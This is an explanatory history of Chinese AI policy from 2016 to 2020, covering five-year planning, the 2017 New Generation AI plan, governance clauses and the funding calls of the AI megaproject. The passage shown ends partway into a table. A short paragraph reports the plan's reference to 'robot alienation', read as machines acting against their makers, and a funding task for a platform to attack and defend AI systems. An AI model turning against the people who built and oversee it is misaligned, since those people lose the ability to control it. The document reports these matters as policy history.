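# Artificial intelligence in China's 13th Five-Year Plan period, 2016 to 2020

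## How Chinese planning works and what the 2016 plans said about AI

China's 13th Five-Year Plan ran from 2016 to 2020. Chinese governments have organised economic policy around five-year plans since 1953, and a modern plan covers almost everything the state wants for the country, from growth and housing to forests, railways and research. The national plan of March 2016 contained only a few scattered references to artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that deals with tasks such as recognising speech and images, translating text and making decisions. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a separate AI strategy with targets to 2030, which later accounts often confuse with the 2016 plan.

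### From the national outline to the ministries

The top-level document is an "outline" (*gangyao*). The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party first adopts recommendations for the coming five years. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, then leads the drafting of an outline based on them, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves. *The 13th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development*, the official English version published by Central Compilation & Translation Press, describes the outline as "a guide to action for market entities" and as a basis on which government performs its duties. It gives companies a strong hint about where state support will go and gives officials tasks to carry out.

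The outline has 25 headline indicators for 2020, none of which measures anything about AI. Thirteen are "obligatory", meaning that governments must deliver them; these concern schooling, rural poverty, run-down housing, land, energy and pollution. The other twelve are "anticipatory", meaning that the state expects the economy to reach them, largely through the market. All four innovation indicators are anticipatory. One of them is spending on research and development, which the planners wanted to raise from 2.1% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2015 to 2.5% in 2020. The 2015 spending was about 1.4 trillion yuan, out of a GDP of 67.7 trillion yuan.

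The outline runs to 80 chapters, and most of its sentences are too general to carry out. Ministries therefore write "special plans" for single fields, and provinces and cities write their own five-year plans. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (July 2016), for example, is based on the outline and two longer-range science strategies. The State Council sent it to every province and ministry with an instruction to implement it "meticulously". The plan repeats three of the outline's innovation targets: research spending at 2.5% of GDP, 12 invention patents per 10,000 people, and a 60% contribution of scientific and technological progress to growth. It adds nine more indicators, including a rise from fourth to second place in the world for citations of scientific papers and a doubling of international patent applications.

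Besides the planning commission, three bodies below the State Council matter for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology manages state research programmes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy, which in this period covered electronics, software and robots. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and after 2020 it wrote most of the country's binding rules on algorithms.

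Some plans come from campaigns that the State Council launches between five-year outlines. One such campaign, Internet Plus, did more for AI in 2016 than the outline did. It began in 2015 as a drive to apply internet technology across the economy, in sectors such as farming, finance and logistics, and it produced its own action plans.

The strongest instrument in the science part of the system is the megaproject, a large research programme that the state selects as a national priority and funds over many years. In 2006 the State Council launched 16 of them under a science and technology plan running to 2020. The government has publicly named 13, and outside observers generally take the other three to be military. In its July 2016 plan the State Council set out in detail what the 13 still had to deliver. The chip-making project was to produce equipment for etching circuits at 14 nanometres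 and achieve breakthroughs in lithography machines at 28 nanometres. The aircraft project was to complete the first flight of the C919 airliner, obtain its certificate and begin deliveries. A field with a megaproject has named products and a team answerable for them, but AI had no such programme in 2016.

### Four mentions in the March outline

The Chinese text of the outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十三个五年规划纲要* (2016), contains the term for AI (*rengong zhineng*) four times in its parts on industry and the internet. One use is in Chapter 25, on information networks. The last sentence of its section on new network technology lists technologies in which the planners wanted breakthroughs: big data and cloud computing, operating systems under Chinese control, high-end industrial and management software, and AI "in emerging fields". Another is in Box 9, a list of major information technology projects,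 where the entry on Internet Plus lists AI tenth among 17 areas, between green ecology and electronic tax services.

The other two are in boxes about industry, outside the internet chapters. Box 7, on advanced equipment, has an entry on robots. Most of it covers speed reducers, controllers and motors, which Chinese robot makers had trouble producing themselves. The entry ends by calling for the commercial use of AI to be promoted in all fields. In Box 8, on emerging industries, the planners wanted AI to become a new source of growth, along with smart hardware, new displays, mobile devices, fifth-generation (5G) phone networks, advanced sensors and wearable devices.

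AI appeared in four clauses, all in lists, which is somewhat more than the one or two passing references usually described but still very little. The planners gave more attention to technologies they cared about more. Big data had its own chapter, and there were targets for electric and other new-energy vehicles (five million produced and sold cumulatively) and high-speed rail (30,000 kilometres of track). AI had no budget, quantity or date, and no ministry had the job of developing it.

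The goal of Chinese leadership in AI by 2030 comes from the State Council's AI strategy of July 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Writers on Chinese technology policy commonly attribute it to the 13th Five-Year Plan, but the plan's outline contains no such goal, and its headline targets end in 2020. The mistake is understandable because the strategy appeared during the plan period and the outline includes a programme called "Science and Technology Innovation 2030". That programme is a list of megaprojects that did not include AI.

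### The Internet Plus AI plan of May 2016

Two months after the outline, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration jointly issued a separate plan for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it into English as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016). The plan's opening sentence ties it to the State Council's 2015 guidelines for Internet Plus and does not mention the five-year outline. Administratively, then, AI began as a branch of internet policy, and the plan's content fits that origin.

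The plan consists of nine project groups under three headings:

| Heading | Project groups |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI industries | Core technology; shared data and computing platforms |
| Intelligent products in key fields | Smart homes; intelligent vehicles; unmanned systems such as drones; smart security |
| Smarter devices | Intelligent terminals such as phones; wearable devices; robots |

Seven of the nine concern things that a company could sell. The other two cover core technology and shared platforms. Under core technology, the ministries wanted research on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and on computing modelled on the brain. They also wanted supporting chips, sensors and operating systems. For the shared platforms, they proposed public libraries of training data (documents, speech, images, video and maps), standard test sets, and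 computing clusters big enough for "ultra-large-scale deep learning". They reasoned that start-ups could save money by borrowing data and computing power instead of building their own.

The plan then lists six supporting measures, on funding, standards, intellectual property, training of specialists, international cooperation and organisation. For funding, the ministries named no sum but undertook to draw on existing central budget lines, industrial funds and research programmes, and to encourage venture capital and corporate bonds. For organisation, they relied on the joint conference of ministries that already ran Internet Plus, and planned regular meetings with AI experts and leading firms. They told departments and regions to clarify the division of responsibilities among themselves, since the plan had not done so.

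By 2018, China was to have the basic elements of an AI industry and a system of standards, technology and industry on a par with the rest of the world, several world-leading companies, and an AI market "measured at the 100-billion level". The unit is the yuan, and 100 billion yuan was about 15 billion US dollars at the time. The market target was loose enough to leave room for anyone who wanted to declare success in 2018. "Level" refers to an order of magnitude, and the drafters did not define which sales count as AI. The full price of a smart television might count, or only its speech recognition software, or neither.

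The ministries addressed only a narrow set of risks. Under standards, they called for rules on cybersecurity and privacy protection, along with technical standards for making devices work together. They wanted better safety management for drones. They also called for assessments of AI systems, but these were to measure how intelligent the systems were. They wrote nothing about ethics, liability when a system causes harm, or workers who lose their jobs to robots. The objectives mention a "green and safe" AI industry, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, an ambiguity that runs through all these documents. Given the rest of the text, it more likely refers here to protecting networks and data.

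The ministries deserve some credit for including a privacy clause so early, but under the smart security project they also encouraged companies to combine image recognition with biometric identification, and supported trials of AI-based public security areas in residential districts and cities. In the robot project, they listed counter-terrorism and riot prevention among the uses. A privacy standard might restrict such systems or might only specify how their makers store the data, and the plan does not make clear which its drafters intended.

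### The megaproject list of July 2016

Box 3 of the March outline listed 15 new megaprojects by name only, divided into six science and technology programmes and nine engineering projects. In its July science and technology plan, the State Council kept the same 15 in the same order and added a sentence or two on what each should achieve.

| Type | Megaproject | Main aims in the July plan |
|---|---|---|
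| Science | Aircraft engines and gas turbines | Overall design, materials, manufacturing and testing |
| Science | Deep-sea station | Technology for exploring and working in the deep sea |
| Science | Quantum communications and computing | Links within and between cities and through free space; a prototype general quantum computer |
| Science | Brain science and brain-inspired research | Principles of cognition, treatment of brain disease, brain-inspired computing |
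| Science | National cyberspace security | Protection of information, defence of networks |
| Science | Deep-space exploration and in-orbit servicing | Maintenance of spacecraft in orbit |
| Engineering | Seed industry | Breeding of plants, animals, forest species and microorganisms |
| Engineering | Clean and efficient use of coal | Cleaner power generation, conversion and carbon capture |
| Engineering | Smart grids | Connection of renewable energy; fully domestic equipment |
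| Engineering | Space-to-ground information networks | Satellite, internet and mobile networks in one system |
| Engineering | Big data | Common technology, a platform for open data, an industry cluster |
| Engineering | Smart manufacturing and robotics | Networked factories, intelligent robots, 3D printing |
| Engineering | Key new materials | Carbon fibre, alloys, semiconductors, rare earths |
| Engineering | Environment of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | Joint control of water, soil and air pollution |
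| Engineering | Health | Precision medicine, chronic disease, birth defects |

Roughly, the science programmes were meant to develop capabilities that China did not yet have, and the engineering projects were meant to put technology to use across an industry or a region. The State Council planned for the new set to overlap with the 13 older projects and gradually replace them, with new ones starting as earlier ones matured.

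AI is not among the 15, though three of them covered related work. The brain programme included brain-inspired computing and what the translators call "brain-like machine intelligence". Big data supplied the raw material for machine learning, and the robotics project covered intelligent robots. A researcher working on neural networks in 2016 could plausibly have worked under any of the three, so AI's absence from the list is weak evidence of how much AI research China was doing. It is better evidence of priorities, because AI shared the brain programme with neurology and the robotics project with machine tools and printers, and nobody had the task of planning for AI as a field in its own right.

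After the list of megaprojects, the State Council provided for a "dynamic adjustment mechanism" that let it add more as science and national needs changed. It named deep-earth exploration and AI as the two fields to choose from. AI was perhaps the weaker candidate, since the end of the same chapter gives only deep-earth exploration as an example of a candidate project. The State Council still used the mechanism to add AI within a year.

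The July plan also mentions AI elsewhere. In the first chapter, the State Council lists it among the fields "progressing by leaps and bounds", with biotechnology, clean energy and new materials. The chapter on industrial technology includes machine learning and "intelligent computing" in a list of computing research to strengthen, together with quantum computing and supercomputers. These passages show that the State Council expected AI to matter, but it had not yet singled it out for the kind of treatment that chips, airliners and nuclear reactors had received for a decade.

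On 29 November 2016 the State Council issued an industrial plan, the *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016). It covers sectors such as information technology, biotechnology and new-energy vehicles, and an appendix names the ministries responsible for each type of technology. The Chinese original, *国务院关于印发“十三五”国家战略性新兴产业发展规划的通知* (2016), puts these industries at about 8% of GDP in 2015; the March outline had set a target of 15%. Its opening assessment lists AI with the internet of things, cloud computing and big data as technologies spreading into every part of the economy and society. The plan also calls the prosperity of the information economy an important mark of national strength.

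## The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017

When the State Council named AI as a possible megaproject in July 2016, work on a separate AI plan was already under way. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, writes in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that the central authorities had by then formally approved its drafting. The drafters could build on strategy research led by Pan Yunhe, a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July.

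### Pan Yunhe's "AI 2.0"

Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that earlier waves of AI had failed because they did not fit the "information environment" of their day, meaning the available data, networks and devices. One of his examples was Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had spent $850 million on a logical inference machine by 1992 without a breakthrough on the main technical problems. Search engines and big data overtook another example, Cyc, an American attempt to write down all common-sense knowledge by hand. Pan thought the environment had changed enough by 2016 for a new stage of AI, which he called "AI 2.0", because phones and sensors were widespread, data was plentiful, and cities and companies wanted AI. He suggested five research directions for China.

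| Direction | What Pan meant | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behaviour | AlphaGo; control of cooling in Google's data centres |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Large groups solving problems together online | Wikipedia; 165,000 volunteers tracing nerve cells in the game EyeWire |
| Cross-media intelligence | Learning from text, images, sound and video together | Generating text descriptions of videos |
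| Human-machine hybrid intelligence | People and machines working as one system | Exoskeletons; robot-assisted surgery |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | Machines that operate themselves, with less emphasis on imitating animals or people | Driverless vehicles; unmanned aircraft |

The list is a research agenda more than a theory, since it mixes methods, ways of organising people and types of product. Pan described a common aim in an editorial early the next year, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017). He wanted AI to combine machine learning from data with knowledge supplied by people, which he expected to make it easier to explain and more general. But in the 2016 paper he thought machines unlikely to surpass human general intelligence within 60 years.

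The 2017 AI plan adopts Pan's five directions almost unchanged, as the first five in a box of eight basic theories for researchers to work on. The other three are advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The five directions appear again in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), the Ministry of Science and Technology's first call for proposals under the AI megaproject. Translators often render the second direction as "swarm intelligence", which suggests military uses more than collaborative projects such as Wikipedia.

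Pan's published paper cites a web page that he consulted in December 2016, five months after the approval, so the paper itself did not start the process. It is better read as a record of the advice the government was getting. Pan also remained involved in the strategy. China's Ministry of Education (2018), in a notice setting up its own group of AI experts, lists him as chief of the national advisory committee on the new AI strategy.

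### The sixteenth megaproject

The Ministry of Science and Technology decided in the first half of 2017 to add AI to the megaprojects, but the exact date is unclear. RealClearDefense's *Swarms at War* cites a ministry item of 16 February 2017 for a national AI "roadmap" to 2030, but the word could refer to the coming plan rather than a megaproject. On 11 March the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters in Beijing that China would launch all 15 megaprojects that year. *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang 2017) reports him discussing quantum computers, brain studies and advanced robotics, but not AI. Wan did say that technologies develop at different rates, so planners needed "a dynamic approach".

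Kania dates the announcement to May 2017, when the ministry said that it would add "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject. On 21 July, the day after the plan came out, Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, told Xinhua that the AI project "will" join Science and Technology Innovation 2030. The ministry therefore probably decided between February and May to add the project, which seems to have formally joined the list when the plan came out or later.

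According to China Daily's *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*, Wan told a congress in Tianjin on 29 June that China would soon release the plan, a national strategy running to 2030. It would include core research projects, more training of specialists, and faster use of AI in education, healthcare and security.

### AlphaGo, Washington and other explanations

Western accounts usually give two reasons for the plan. The first is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Kania repeats a common description of the match as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI when a Western machine beat the best Asian players at Go* reports that two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played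 a role. The timing also fits, because approval to draft the plan came within about four months of the match.

However, China was already developing AI policy before the AlphaGo match. The State Council's 2015 guidelines for Internet Plus covered AI, and in the same year Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu and a member of a national political advisory body, proposed a "China Brain" programme of heavy state investment. A proposal published in a Chinese science journal shortly after the match, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), opens with AlphaGo's victory but soon turns to two existing policies, Internet Plus and the manufacturing strategy Made in China 2025. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), which describes a survey co-written by several people who had worked on the plan, gives the plan's dates as "2015–2030", a small clue that its origins predate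 the match. AlphaGo probably made senior leaders pay attention to a case that advisers and companies were already making. Its victory over Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to explain the decision to write a plan, though it could have encouraged the drafters to aim higher.

The second explanation is that China was responding to the Obama administration's AI reports. The main reports came out in October and December 2016, after the central authorities had approved the drafting of the plan, so they cannot have prompted it, but they may well have influenced its content. In the plan, the State Council writes that the major developed countries treat AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China must take the initiative. It does not name the United States or mention AlphaGo. Pan's paper has a good deal about American companies but nothing about the American government's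 reports.

Officials preferred to talk about China's own needs. Li Meng, another vice-minister of science and technology, denied that the plan was meant to challenge other countries, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). An official could be expected to say this, but the plan's text gives him some support. The State Council wanted AI to supply new growth as the economy slowed and to help with an ageing population and environmental limits. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who translated the plan, also thought its drafters were concerned mainly with domestic problems, as they wrote in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). They pointed to an institutional motive as well, since the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and a national AI programme gave it something important to run.

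That last motive explains much of the plan's form, including its megaproject and its office inside the ministry, but AlphaGo better explains why the plan came in 2017. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so the state was partly catching up with private industry.

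### Three stages to 2030

The State Council divided the plan's goals into three stages, each with a target for China's global position in AI, two figures for industry output, and a goal for law and ethics.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with the advanced world level | Major breakthroughs in theory; world-leading in some areas | World-leading overall; the "primary" world centre of AI innovation |
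| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Law and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and rules in some areas | First laws, norms and policies; capability to assess and control AI security | A more comprehensive system of laws, norms and policies |

The New Generation AI Development Plan ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and described it as a leader in speech and image recognition. But it also said the country lacked major original results and was behind in core algorithms, high-end chips and top specialists.

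The output targets imply steady growth for the core industry, meaning AI products and services themselves. Growing from 150 billion to 400 billion yuan in five years requires an increase of about 22% a year, and growing from 400 billion to 1 trillion yuan over the next five requires about 20% a year. These rates are fast but not extraordinary for a young industry.

For the related industries, which cover the wider business that AI drives, the same calculation gives growth of 38% a year to 2025 and then only 15%. The ratio between the two measures also varies, with related industries 6.7 times the size of the core in 2020, 12.5 times in 2025 and 10 times in 2030. A model of how AI spreads through an economy would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which looks much more like the result of choosing round numbers. The State Council did not define either measure or say whether the larger figure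 includes the smaller, so officials would again have considerable freedom in deciding what to count.

### "1 + N" and who was in charge

The New Generation AI Development Plan called its research programme "1 + N". The "1" was a new AI megaproject, which was to concentrate on basic theory and on technologies that many applications share, and to study AI's economic and social effects. The "N" referred to existing programmes, including the older megaprojects for chips, basic software and chip-making equipment, and the newer ones for brain science, quantum computing, robotics and big data. The plan directed the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, to support more work across disciplines, and called for the national research and development programme to spend more on AI.

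This arrangement gave AI its own programme without taking any away from other fields, such as brain research and robotics. Its weakness was that the programmes were hard to coordinate. The State Council asked for clear boundaries between tasks but did not define them in the plan, and it attached no budget.

For the coordinating, it relied on several bodies:

- A leading small group for reform of the science and technology system, one of the high-level committees that settle questions between ministries, was to take overall charge and decide the major policies.
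- The Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the megaproject, with the help of an existing joint conference of ministries.
- A new office inside the ministry was to carry out the plan from day to day.
- A new advisory committee of experts was to study long-range questions and assess major decisions.

The State Council also tasked the leading small group with promoting AI law. Creemers and colleagues noted that a different and sometimes competing group oversaw the Cyberspace Administration. Formal responsibility for AI rules therefore began on the science side of the government rather than with the internet regulator.

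Creemers, one of the four translators, called the plan "not a moonshot" because it had dozens of objectives instead of a single clear one, including some that were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still expected the government to put considerable resources into it. His criticism is partly fair, since the plan covers farm machinery, court records, 5G networks and school programming lessons but sets few clear priorities among them.

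### Social governance, policing and the army

Some of the passages on "social governance", which deal with how the state manages society, describe ordinary public services, such as traffic control, pollution monitoring and software to help courts read documents and analyse cases. The New Generation AI Development Plan goes beyond these services in its opening chapter, which states that AI can follow changes in "group cognition and psychology", warn of major developments and help the authorities react, and that it is therefore irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. The plan also proposes combining AI with blockchain in a new social credit system.

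In the plan's passage on public security, the State Council called for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent" police products, and for monitoring platforms to serve community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. The Internet Plus AI plan had treated smart security mostly as a market for companies, while the 2017 plan also made it a task for government. The same passage covers food safety and warnings of earthquakes and floods, so not all of it is surveillance policy. But Kania, in her part of the translators' analysis, pointed out that the authorities were already using facial recognition to find both criminals and dissidents.

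Military-civil integration, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and the civilian economy, is one of the plan's six main tasks. The plan called for regular contact between universities, companies, research institutes and the arms industry. It also called for AI to support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment, and for technology to pass from the army to civilian firms. Three military and military-civil bodies took part when the ministry set up the plan's office in November 2017, which suggests that the task was meant seriously. It is less clear how much of the exchange would work in practice, since Kania cautioned that adapting breakthroughs from one side for use on the other would not be straightforward.

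### The governance clauses

Unlike the ministries' Internet Plus AI plan of fourteen months earlier, the State Council's plan dealt with ethics, liability and lost jobs, mostly in a chapter of "guarantee measures" near the end. Triolo and Webster, two of the translators, called this "uncommonly foresighted". The drafters indicated their approach in the chapter's first heading, where they called for laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI".

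The three dated goals are the firmest part, but they are still loose. For 2020 the State Council wanted norms and rules only "in some areas", so an ethics document and a few local regulations would probably have been enough. The 2025 goal, an ability to assess and control AI security, is more demanding because it requires people, tests and institutions as well as documents. (The Chinese *anquan* could again mean security, safety or both.) The 2030 goal was a "more comprehensive" system, and almost any further law would meet it.

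The New Generation AI Development Plan calls for research into civil and criminal responsibility, privacy and property, and for the government to establish a system of traceability and accountability. Traceability means that a harmful result can be traced to the component or decision that caused it, and accountability means that someone is then held responsible. The plan does not specify who. It asks officials to clarify the "main body" of AI, a literal translation of a Chinese legal term for a party that can hold rights and duties, and to determine what those rights and duties are. That party might be the designer, the manufacturer, the operator or, at least in theory, the system itself.

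The plan comes closest to designing a regulatory system in its clause on supervision. Under a two-tier structure, designers would be accountable for how they build a system and the authorities would supervise how people apply it, so that oversight would cover the algorithm, the product and its use. This is sensible, since a face recognition program might work well and still be put to a bad use, or the reverse. But the State Council named no regulator, did not say which systems would need approval, and set no penalties. The plan also relied heavily on companies' "self-discipline", backed by tougher action against those that abused data or violated privacy.

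The plan gave more technical detail on risk assessment, which was to consider a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces its results) and possible economic effects. It called for test methods, indicators, a test platform covering several fields, and security certification. It also listed standard test data and tools for evaluating the security of algorithms among the platforms to build. Assessments were to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. The State Council promised retraining and a system of lifelong learning for workers whose simple, repetitive jobs might disappear.

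The strangest phrase in the plan is in its sentence on international cooperation, where the State Council undertakes to study shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". "Robot alienation" translates *jiqiren yihua*. *Yihua* is the standard translation of Marx's term for the alienation of workers from what they produce, but it can also mean turning into something different or hostile. Applied to robots, it most likely refers to machines that come to act against the people who made them. The plan does not explain the phrase, and two words are weak evidence of Chinese views on AI takeover. Still, the State Council, China's cabinet, raised the problem in 2017 and thought that countries should study it together.

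The clauses that seem most likely to produce results are those that call for something specific. The State Council singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for early safety regulations, so that companies could put them to use quickly, and it asked for a code of conduct for AI product designers. The test platform and the security tools are also specific enough to build and inspect. The plan committed to traceability and two-tier supervision in principle but assigned nobody to carry them out. It mostly called for study of criminal liability, ethics, national security risks and robot alienation.

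The plan's governance clauses contain no specific limits on the police or the courts. Their wording on privacy and data abuse concerns industry, although the plan also encourages the state to collect facial data, video and signs of changing public mood.

In his interview, Wang said the ministry would first start the megaproject, run local trials, encourage open-source platforms, and combine policy research with publicity. Asked about risks, he promised research on law, supervision of companies and better training for workers, and he too singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for regulation.

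## Money, ministries and results, 2017 to 2020

The State Council attached no budget to the 2017 AI plan, so its effect depended on what ministries, cities and companies did with it. Within nine months, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Education had each written their own plan.

### Targets for products and universities

The industry ministry published its plan for 2018 to 2020 in December 2017 (English version in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). Lu Chuncong of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, explained in China Daily (2017) that the ministry concentrated on building an industry, while the State Council had concentrated on technological breakthroughs. The ministry's plan was much more specific than the State Council's and set figures that a laboratory could check.

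| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition in Chinese | 96% average accuracy across settings; over 92% from five metres away |
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Over 97% of faces detected; over 90% identified correctly |
| Medical image analysis | Over 95% of common diseases detected; under 1% false negatives; under 5% false positives |
| Chips for neural networks in data centres | 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision |

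Two of the medical figures are inconsistent. A system that finds only 95% of cases has a false negative rate of 5%, the share of cases it misses. The drafters may have meant two different measures, but a company reading the plan could not have known which one it had to meet.

The speech target looks like a success. China Electronics News (2019) reported that by December 2019 the main Chinese platforms, including those of Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou, were all above 97%. However, the comparison is loose, because the ministry's figure was an average across settings, while companies often quote results for clear speech at close range. The target was also modest if several companies could pass it a year early.

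The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) set goals for universities with the same target years as the State Council's plan. By 2020 universities were to have the basic research and teaching system in place. By 2025 they were to produce some original results of international significance, and by 2030 to be the main force behind China's AI centres. The ministry wanted new degrees on an "AI + X" model, which combines AI with a subject such as biology, psychology or law. It also wanted more textbooks and online courses, and temporary posts in companies for lecturers.

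Its targets for 2020 were 100 "AI + X" majors and 50 AI schools, institutes or research centres, according to a Chinese newspaper report of 13 April 2018. Universities can reach such numbers quickly, in some cases by renaming a department, so the totals are weak evidence of teaching quality.

### National platforms and pilot zones

The ministries had proposed shared AI platforms for start-ups in 2016. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to run these "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. Ten more companies followed in August 2019, including Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the phone maker Xiaomi, bringing the total to 15.

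Most of these companies were already strong in the field the ministry assigned them. Baidu had been working on self-driving cars for years, and iFlytek had built its whole business on speech. The ministry was therefore mostly recognising existing leaders, although the title may have helped the companies with local officials and customers.

The ministry also named pilot zones, where a city could try out AI policies and uses before the rest of the country. Beijing became the first in February 2019, and Shanghai followed in May. The ministry wanted about 20 zones by 2023 and had approved 13 by the end of 2020, including Shenzhen, Hangzhou and the rural county of Deqing. Provinces and cities also wrote their own AI plans.

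From about 2015, local governments set up "guidance funds" that could pay for such plans. These state-backed investment funds put public money into favoured industries and try to attract private money alongside it. Cheung, Naughton and Hagt (2022), in *China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power*, calculate that funds created in 2017 had fundraising targets totalling about 3.3 trillion yuan, compared with less than 0.9 trillion for those created in 2019. Central government funds accounted for 19% of the money over the whole period, and the usual estimate is that funds raised only about 60% of what they announced. These sums cover all favoured industries, so they are an upper limit on what the funds provided for AI and probably far above the real figure.

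### The megaproject's yearly calls

The AI megaproject, the "1" in the plan's "1 + N" design, was the central government's most direct instrument. In the megaproject's first call for proposals, for 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 870 million yuan (about $130 million) for 16 research tasks. Seven were on basic theory, seven on technologies that many applications share, and two on sensors and chips. The theory tasks included neural networks that learn from little data, decision-making in games where players cannot see all the information, and systems that keep a human in the loop. The ministry wanted the last of these partly to avoid bad decisions and "loss of control" caused by AI's limits.

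If the ministry had funded the maximum of 39 projects that its rules allowed, each would have received about 22 million yuan on average. A project could involve up to ten organisations, so a single laboratory might get only two or three million. Applicants for the shared-technology tasks had to provide at least one yuan for every yuan of state money, and applicants for the sensor and chip tasks at least two.

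The ministry's earlier draft planned three-year projects, from 2018 to 2020, tied to the State Council's goals for 2020. The final rules allowed three to five years, so much of the research could run past 2020, the deadline for China to catch up. The megaproject can therefore have contributed little to the results of 2020.

The next call offered less money but had more tasks. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, its guide to the 2020 call, lists 22 tasks and 560 million yuan in funding. One task covers the theory of AI safety or security (*anquan*) and a platform for testing it. The winning team had to prove mathematically that certain properties hold for at least three common types of deep learning model with a million or more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It also had to build tests for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters,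 and a platform on which researchers could attack and defend AI systems. The size threshold was lower for the proofs because proving a property is much harder than testing for it.

Other tasks in 2020 were closer to the everyday work of government. One was to develop software to mark school examinations, including essays. Another was to develop a system to detect "social risk", which had to collect material from 100,000 public sources in at least 20 languages and run at least 100 algorithms for spotting risks and supporting decisions. The State Council had hoped AI could warn the authorities of changes in public mood, and this system had a similar purpose.

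For 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, according to its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*. Eight were on chips and basic software, and two more were on software for designing chips. The ministry wanted a chip for training neural networks that could do 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, over six times the industry ministry's target for 2020. The chip had to work with Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore programming frameworks. By then, American export controls had made the supply of foreign chips uncertain. The ministry also added a group of tasks on public emergencies, including two on epidemics.

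The accompanying notice, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), explains how teams were chosen for funding. Teams first submitted a proposal of about 3,000 characters. Reviewers kept three or four proposals for every project they expected to fund, and the team leaders defended them by video. The experts who had written the guide could not apply. If a task attracted no more teams than there were projects to fund, the ministry shelved it and reconsidered the call. These rules are fairly ordinary for competitive research funding, and they leave officials less room to favour a particular company than the word "megaproject" suggests.

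In August 2022 the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 472 million yuan for 16 AI tasks. Its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* includes a task on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Up to eight teams were to spend a year on it, after which the ministry would continue to fund the best. The teams had to be able to train models with more than 100 billion parameters on Chinese chips and publish the results as open-source software. Officials had noticed the technology before it became famous, but they listed it alongside tasks on steelmaking, container ports, crop insurance and AI legislation.

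The ministry marked the 2022 guide as visible only to registered users of its website, and later calls are harder to follow. The megaproject continues as a "National Science and Technology Major Program". NYU Shanghai's notice to researchers, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), announces the first round of 2026 projects on 17 June, with the same limit of ten organisations per project. Applicants must log in to see the full guide.

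The calls of 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 offered about 2.4 billion yuan in total. By Cheung and colleagues' figures, China spent roughly a thousand times as much on all research and development in 2020 alone. The government publishes no total for its own spending on AI, of which the megaproject is clearly only a part. A separate state programme on cloud computing and big data offered 625 million yuan in its 2018 call, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *“云计算和大数据”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017), and one of its four directions included "human-like intelligence". Universities, the army, the police and local governments also spent money on AI. The megaproject's budget therefore doesn't show how much the Chinese state spent on AI, but it was too small to have paid for China's AI industry.

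### The science targets

China met most of the targets in the State Council's July 2016 science plan, according to Cheung and colleagues, who compared the targets with the results for 2020.

| Indicator | 2015 | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
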